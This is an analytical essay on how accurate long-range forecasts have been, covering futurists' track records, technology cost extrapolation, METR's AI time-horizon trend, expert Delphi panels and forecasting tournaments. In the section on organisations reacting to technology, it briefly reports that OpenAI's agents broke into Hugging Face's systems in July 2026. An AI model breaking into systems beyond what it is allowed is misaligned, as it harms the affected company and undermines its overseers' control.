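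Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly scored predictions too generously. Karnofsky counted Kurzweil's "weakly true" predictions together with the "true" ones, and he left out the novelists' near misses, which Luu would count as misses. If a writer has 45 predictions that are clearly right, 30 that are clearly wrong and 25 near misses, the hit rate is 60% when the near misses are dropped and 45% when they count as failures. Luu also objects that some of the predictions Arb rated "unambiguously right" aren't predictions at all. In one passage, the writer only asks whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, so no outcome could have proved him wrong.

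Luu's own scores for well-known futurists are much lower. He took his subjects from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, in which Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. The business author Patrick Dixon got 10% for a 1998 book. Luu could not score several others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, because their predictions were too vague.

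For contrast, Luu looked at people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions about software in 2004 and got about half right. Luu attributes the difference to knowledge. Yegge knew his subject in detail and judged his own mistakes more harshly than Luu did, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to fields they barely understood. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own field, and Luu admits he picked him from memory because he had done well.

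Luu's critics rightly object that strict scoring ignores how late a predicted event arrives. Suppose someone in 1960 predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and it happens in 2011. Strict scoring marks her wrong, just as it would someone who predicted the event for 1965. That suits a reader who needs the date, such as an investor deciding when to build a factory, but it is too harsh for one who wants to know whether the event will happen. Critics also thought Luu dismissed Armstrong's assessors too quickly. He distrusted them partly because of one mistaken comment on the website where many of them wrote.

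The two men disagree most about what this record implies for AI forecasts. Luu thinks that careful-looking forecasts of transformative AI have the same fault as the older predictions, even though they use probabilities, because they depend on guesses about how cheap computing will become. He mistakenly wrote that a sixfold increase in computing power raised one model's probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%. The increase was more than 800-fold, and he corrected the post after a reader pointed out the error. His general criticism doesn't depend on that example.

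Luu makes the stronger case about the numbers, at least for predictions with dates. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't require much accuracy. He is answering people who say that long-range prediction is hopeless, and a writer who gets a third or a half of some fairly hard predictions right is enough to refute them. His further claim, that today's researchers will do better because they work harder, has no similar support. Supporting it would require a scored record of careful forecasts over thirty years or more, and the oldest forecasts of the kind he has in mind are much younger than that.

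### A sceptic keeps score

If enthusiasts usually predict things too early, a sceptic should do better, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a long public test. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), finds that they have held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. Half a year later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven more ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open, none due before 2030.

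One of the seven was that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. People called him a pessimist for it in 2018, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

Most of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than" a given date, so they come true if nothing happens. Someone who knew only that new technology tends to be late would also have done well. Brooks took more risk when he also gave a latest date. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week to begin between 2022 and 2026, but one of the two companies selling such flights stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles, and the other announced a two-year pause in January 2026. He also admits that he did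 not foresee how fast SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, whose cumulative launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

Brooks also scores his own predictions. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts language models as fulfilling this, though he says he had no idea it would be them. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict scorer could mark the prediction wrong.

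His treatment of Waymo raises a similar problem. He doesn't regard its cars as truly driverless, because remote staff step in when they get stuck. He agreed to count them for the fifty-city prediction, since it would come true either way. But he still lists as open his prediction that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. Many Waymo riders would say San Francisco already has one.

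Even with these deductions, Brooks did much better than people who promised fleets of robot taxis by the early 2020s. His explanation, which is close to Max More's, is that people hear of a research result and expect it to change everything within a few years, but a new technology takes decades to spread widely enough to reshape the world's economy. His record supports this for machines that have to work among people, on streets and in homes. It is less informative about software, where he made few predictions and the biggest development of the period surprised him.

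Gary Marcus, another critic of claims about AI, has a shorter record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 (94%) as correct, but he did the scoring himself and was looking only one year ahead. Forecasters can score themselves too generously. Luu describes a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10 for a set of predictions, while most readers who discussed them gave him 0 or at most 1.

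### Right about the machine, wrong about the year

In all these records, some kinds of prediction did better than others. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old predictions, suggests that well-educated people in general have greatly underestimated what would become technically possible, while futurists judged this much better. But the futurists were often too optimistic about timing, and they showed little ability to foresee a technology's social effects or which inventions would sell.

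Three of the four best forecasts in *The Year 2000* were about computing and communications. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies whose costs keep falling, because each fall lets more people experiment, which helps the trend continue. Human hibernation had no such trend. Kurzweil's errors partly fit the same pattern. A reader of Armstrong's first study noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software were generally better.

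A correct trend can still lead to a wrong forecast of what people will do. Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would soon have a great many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't consider whether people with mobiles would still want extra lines at home. In the nineteenth century, people knew that airships could fly, and many writers predicted that they would capture cities and sink navies. Those forecasts depended on details such as wind resistance and frame strength, which nobody could work out until engineers had built large airships.

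None of these studies counts what the futurists failed to mention. A writer who made ten correct predictions but never thought of the web would get a perfect score. This is hard to fix because the list of things a person did not predict is endless. Anyone who searches enough stories can also find a forerunner for almost anything. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", published in 1946, describes home computers linked in a network that answers people's questions, but he presented it as fiction, and many other stories of the time described things that never happened.

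Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 have come true late, or nearly come true. By 2020, the reader who had praised his software predictions thought that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had only just become good enough to count. Most teaching and meetings went online that year, as Kurzweil had predicted, but because of a pandemic. The technology had been ready for about a decade, but people had preferred to meet in person. Other predictions remain wrong, including that computers would have switched from silicon to carbon nanotubes and that self-driving cars would be everywhere.

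Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. One reader gave the first idea a 15% chance and the second 25%, leaving 60% for neither. Most of the predictions will stay true once they come true, so Kurzweil's score will almost certainly rise. Forecasters could learn how to correct Kurzweil's dates only if the scorers also recorded how late each prediction was, and if the delays turned out to be similar.

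## How far ahead can a technological trend be extrapolated?

Forecasts of what a technology will cost are easier to check than Kurzweil's predictions, because many price records go back decades. Researchers can extend the trend from data up to some past year and compare the forecast with what happened, a method called hindcasting. Repeating this for many technologies shows how large the error tends to be five, ten or twenty years ahead.

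### Forecasts from every past year

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well six formulas predicted the past costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. The technologies included transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The best-known formula, Moore's law, holds in its general form that unit cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, holds that unit cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles.

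Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made large errors in its forecasts, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the data. Information technologies improved faster than most others but followed the same sort of curve.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production doubles every three years. Each doubling then cuts the cost by 27%, and both laws fit the data equally well. If growth later slows and cumulative production doubles only every six years, Moore's law still forecasts a 65% fall in cost over the next ten years, but Wright's law forecasts 41%. A forecaster with data only from before the slowdown can't tell which to believe. Using both laws gives little protection against error,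 because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction.

### How fast the error grows

To put error bars on such forecasts, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

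Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock, with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, the next forecast starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the old trend line.

A forecaster who estimates *μ* from the last *m* years and looks *τ* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will add up to a variance of *K*²*τ*. The estimate of *μ* is also slightly off, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The total is about

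*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For solar panels, *K* = 0.15. With *m* = 20, the standard deviation ten years ahead is 0.15 × √15 = 0.58. Because these are logarithms, the cost could easily be above or below the forecast by a factor of e^0.58, or 1.8. Thirty years ahead, the factor is 3.7. Once *τ* exceeds *m*, uncertainty about the true slope adds more to the forecast error than all future shocks combined.

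Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, fitting the drift to only five yearly changes at a time. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for twenty years ahead or less. The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. Allowing for this raises the factors in the example to about 2.2 at ten years and 5.8 at thirty, though Farmer and Lafond did not test forecasts as far as thirty years ahead. At the longest distances they tested, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

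Their sample makes prediction look somewhat easier than it was. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power. Experts did no better, and for several decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

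Even so, the formula implies that the direction of change becomes easier to predict further ahead, although the level becomes harder to predict. With the larger errors, a cost falling by 10% a year has about a 74% chance of being below today's level in one year, 90% in ten years and 96% in thirty.

The faster costs fall, the less a given error in forecast cost changes the date at which the cost reaches a given level. If a cost forecast for a decade ahead is off by a factor of 2.2, and costs fall by 10% a year, the date is off by about eight years. For transistors, whose costs fell by about 40% a year with a *K* of 0.24, the same calculation gives a larger cost error, a factor of 3.5, but a date error of only two and a half years. This supports Kurzweil's claim that a large mistake about computing power shifts his dates by relatively little, provided that the steep trend continues.

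### The task time horizon

The trend that AI forecasters cite most often is the task time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each of them. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve, which one can write as

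*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours. When *t* = *h* the chance is one-half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

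*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Forecasters therefore have several doubling times to choose from. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024, though it later corrected a fitting mistake that had affected the measurements. Other accounts from 2026 give about four months. The choice matters a great deal because reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, or 2.1 from a 40-hour week.

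| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 40 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 8 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 13 months |

The starting point is also uncertain. The 16-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of test tasks. The figure was a lower bound, because the set had too few long tasks to find where the model would start to fail.

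METR has since extended the suite, and the new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued from Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in about April 2027.

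Farmer and Lafond's formula can't give error bars for that date because nobody has tested it on anything that improves so quickly. A quantity that doubles every four months improves about two and a half times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of their 53 technologies.

### When the slope changes

The AI series is long enough for a small hindcast. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and METR's paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for it and a doubling time of about seven months for the series. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of about nine and a half hours. The reported horizon of a working week is about four times longer. A four-month doubling time would have given about 33 hours, but there was little evidence for that rate in April 2025. The paper mentioned only that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

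In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year, and her forecast was too low even though she allowed for a faster trend. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median at 24, with an 80% chance that the answer would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that she considered her forecast much too conservative. By November the figure was close to her 80th percentile, although METR had measured it on a different suite. Given her stated range, the miss was modest, and the forecast was much more informative than a single number would have been.

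Nobody could have inferred the cause of the change in slope from the earlier data points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's series sped up by 40% that October. It links both changes to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. This is a small example of Popper's difficulty, because the trend depended on an invention that came after the forecast.

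The slope may be changing again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. The estimate is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

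Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues instead that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The disagreement resembles the one between Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production. If spending drives the curve, its slope will fall when investors stop increasing their funding, and that slowdown would not be foreseeable from a chart that plots progress only against time.

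### When the measure runs out

As models' scores on a benchmark approach 100%, the benchmark stops distinguishing between them, and researchers call it saturated. On a new benchmark, nearly every model scores zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A benchmark is useful to forecasters only between these two stages, and that period has become short.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected 43-problem version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

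On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, the best leading model scored 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The September score came from Astra, using the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Someone extrapolating this trend would first have to decide which of Astra's two scores to use.

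METR's suite ran short of hard tasks in the same way. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Lee therefore doubted whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The November results make the acceleration more credible, but METR had to estimate more of the human completion times for the tasks behind them.

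Epoch AI reduces the problem by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, with arbitrary units, so harder tests can replace those that saturate. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use the reasoning method.

This series has been steadier than METR's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a 90% interval about 7 points wide, equal to about half a year of progress. Adding 14 points a year to that score gives 165 for September 2026, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

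The index and the time horizon also show similar rates of progress. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

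One of these trends is linear and the other exponential, though both describe the same models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. If he is right, we can't tell from the shape of a curve whether AI "itself" is improving exponentially. We can still forecast the index or the horizon, but we also have to say what a higher number would let people do.

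### When the measure and the work come apart

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that they involve no other people or AI agents, seldom penalize mistakes and leave little room for judgement. It also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If their times are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor but the doubling time is correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task.

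The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

Data from inside AI companies now let us compare METR's trend with real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That means it doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but in October it was still far below a working week.

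At 80% success, the same fit gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and these figures lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam, who uses OpenAI's fuller figures and adjusts them for badly specified tasks, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 for Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher. Whether AI research is speeding up as the charts suggest may therefore depend on how reliable AI's help has to be.

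OpenAI's figures have a weakness too, since researchers may have given the models harder or vaguer work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, so the two kinds of data are more useful together than either alone.

Some of METR's newer measures test work that is closer to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which human work became better value. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

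For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Without any successes, there is no trend to extrapolate, so nobody can yet use this test to predict when AI will be good at choosing what to measure or investigate.

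### From a number to its effects

A long and steady record can support a forecast of the quantity it measures. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of prices to estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. A company choosing between energy sources could use that estimate, but it would also have to forecast the costs of installation, which had fallen more slowly than those of the panels, and of storage, which Nagy and colleagues left out of their own solar forecast. Price records also don't cover the residents and planning rules that determine whether a town will allow a solar farm.

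The same gap exists for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's month of work costs $15,000, while an AI system attempts the same job for $2,000 and succeeds half the time. If a manager can check each attempt for $3,000, a success costs $10,000 on average, and the company saves money. If checking costs $6,000, a success costs $16,000, and the employee is cheaper. A forecaster could predict the month-long horizon exactly and still not know which companies would use the system, because the chart omits the cost of checking and the harm from undetected mistakes.

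Organisations also react to what the technology does. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after July, when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A perfect forecast of the time horizon for that year would not have included the break-in or OpenAI's response to it.

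## Do expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets do better?

Forecasters can combine the judgments of people who know a subject to address questions that charts of past progress can't answer, such as how a company will respond to a break-in or whether it will trust an AI system with a month's work. An expert survey collects each person's estimate once. In a Delphi study, the experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Forecasting tournaments score predictions against what happens, and prediction markets let people bet on the outcome. These methods produce a number for almost any question, even one nobody knows much about, so we need to know how accurate their long-range forecasts have been.

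### The Delphi method

RAND, a research organisation in California, developed the Delphi method because experts in a meeting may follow the loudest voice or refuse to abandon a position in front of their colleagues. As Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method*, the experts answer questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. After each round, the organisers report the range of answers and ask people at the extremes for their reasons. In the next round, everyone sees those reasons and can change their estimate.

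*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes RAND's best-known use of the method. The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 responded, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, received four questionnaires about two months apart. For scientific breakthroughs, each expert divided the probability of an event among several periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that expert gave it an even chance of happening. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

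When the organisers repeated a question, the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of what it had been. This would be encouraging if the experts were converging on the truth. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that accuracy rises over successive rounds on questions whose answers researchers can check. *Delphi Critique* argues that part of the agreement comes from group suggestion, and that experts' results can rarely be distinguished from laypeople's. Both could be right, since people may move towards the group's answer because the group has better information or simply to conform.

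Even after several rounds, panelists disagreed more about events they expected to be further away. If the median date was *x* years ahead, the quartiles were on average about 2*x*/3 and 5*x*/3 years ahead. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, the middle half of the answers would therefore run from about 1988 to 2024. This spread can understate the real uncertainty, because experts who all make the same mistake will agree closely.

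### What became of RAND's forecasts

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into pictures of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, organ transplants would be common, and automatic translating machines would help people communicate. They expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars, fusion would supply energy, and medicine would offer general immunization against bacteria and viruses. They forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, but it was about 6.1 billion. Their forecast for 2100 was 8 billion, and the population had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020 (Bauman, 2020, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*).

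In a quick review of his own study, Gordon counted 13 forecasts as on target, including oral contraceptives, artificial organs and centralized data banks, and listed five big misses. He counted a forecast as on target if the event had happened, regardless of when. Automated translation counted as a success, although the panels had expected it by 1984 and even Kurzweil's later date for translating telephones proved too early.

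In general, expert panels seem to be better at predicting what will happen than when. Fye (2013) compared technology forecasts made by different methods and found that events predicted by experts were more likely to have happened, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately. Forecasts for shorter periods were also more accurate.

Japan has a longer record. Its government has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of technology roughly every five years since the early 1970s. About twenty years after the first survey, NISTEP, the country's science policy institute, assessed 530 of its 644 topics and found that 64% had come about at least in part. The 530 were the topics due before 1991 plus later ones that had already come true, which inflates the success rate. Most of the successes were also partial. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) puts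 the share of topics that had fully come about after twenty years at 28% for the first survey and 10% for the fifth. Nobody compared the expected years with the actual ones, so the surveys can't show how late the successes were.

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a smaller study in which researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions eight years later. The forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

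### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists in world politics for probabilities, which he could score. Most of his questions resolved within five years. The specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields, or a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Their accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, faster on some subjects than others.

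His later work identified people who do better. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and updated them as news came in. Tetlock's team called the top 2% superforecasters, and most of them kept their advantage the following year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary forecasters were 100 days before it. That is a large advantage, but nearly all the questions resolved within about a year.

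Only one good test spans decades. In 1988 and 1997, alongside his main project, Tetlock asked small groups to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power after a verified test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. In 1997 only, forecasters also estimated the likelihood of about 40 possible secessions and border changes, nine of which happened.

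The table compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters over all three periods. A lower Brier score is better.

| | Proliferation: experts | Proliferation: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Events given over 50% that did not happen | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Events given under 50% that happened | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

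Experts on proliferation clearly did better than the others. When they called an event likely, they were wrong half as often. They also missed fewer events, so they weren't catching more just by predicting more. Experts on borders had no advantage. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed reader of the news to miss key facts. The same reader may know about as much as a specialist about whether two neighbouring countries will fight over a border.

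Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead in both subjects, but 2.5 times faster for borders. On the fitted lines, the average Brier score worsens by 0.04 between 5 and 25 years ahead for proliferation, and by 0.10 for borders. Even so, the 25-year border forecasts scored about 0.15, which is better than the 0.17 scored by someone who knew in advance that nine of the 40 changes would happen and gave all 40 a 22.5% chance.

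Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people allowed properly for time. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 20% chance over five years therefore becomes 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, and the proliferation experts came closest to the formula. This mistake matters for AI too, because a 5% chance of a breakthrough in each of the next 25 years amounts to a 72% chance over the whole period.

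The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but the evidence is thin. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four proliferation experts, and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A forecast of a transformed world concerns a period when such subjects would start to change quickly.

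Their questions about nuclear war show another danger, which is that people who dismiss a rare disaster score better until it happens. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the average chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, while the others put it at 18%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on these questions compared with 0.73 for the others.

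Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for such events, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln *p* when an event they gave probability *p* happens. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6, and one who gave it 10% scores 2.3. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, so Brier scoring gives the first forecaster much less reason to fear being wrong than logarithmic scoring does.

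### Why few long-range forecasts have been scored

Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and found little. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of them, but it was hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. Open Philanthropy also notes that a precise forecast may become uncheckable because the agency that measured the quantity may have stopped measuring it. Researchers who start a better study today must wait ten years or more for results. Few careers or grants reward that, and forecasters have little reason to try hard when nobody will check their answers for so long.

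Prediction markets supply an incentive, since traders lose money when they are wrong. Each contract pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. But at long range the price also reflects the cost of waiting. Suppose a contract pays out in 25 years and safe investments earn 4% a year. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance should pay no more than

0.50 / 1.04²⁵ = $0.19

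and an observer who read the price as a probability would conclude 19%. A market can correct this by paying interest on the money it holds. It can't correct for an event that would make money worthless, because nobody gains by winning that bet.

Another approach is to ask forecasters to predict the median answer of a skilled group and to reward those who come close. This gives people a reason to think carefully today about the year 2100, but it rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong.

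### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, used both kinds of scoring in a tournament on risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered questions about outcomes by dates ranging from a couple of years ahead to 2100. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. They could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

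Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. If one group had only lacked facts that the other knew, it should have changed its mind, so the groups probably disagreed about how to weigh general arguments against past frequencies.

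By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

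Both groups forecast AI benchmark results poorly. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On average, superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030. Across this and three other benchmarks (school mathematics competitions, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts), superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

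The experts had the advantage on these questions, so superforecasters must have made up the difference on other subjects. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying such factors across all four benchmarks would wrongly treat them as independent, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind them all.

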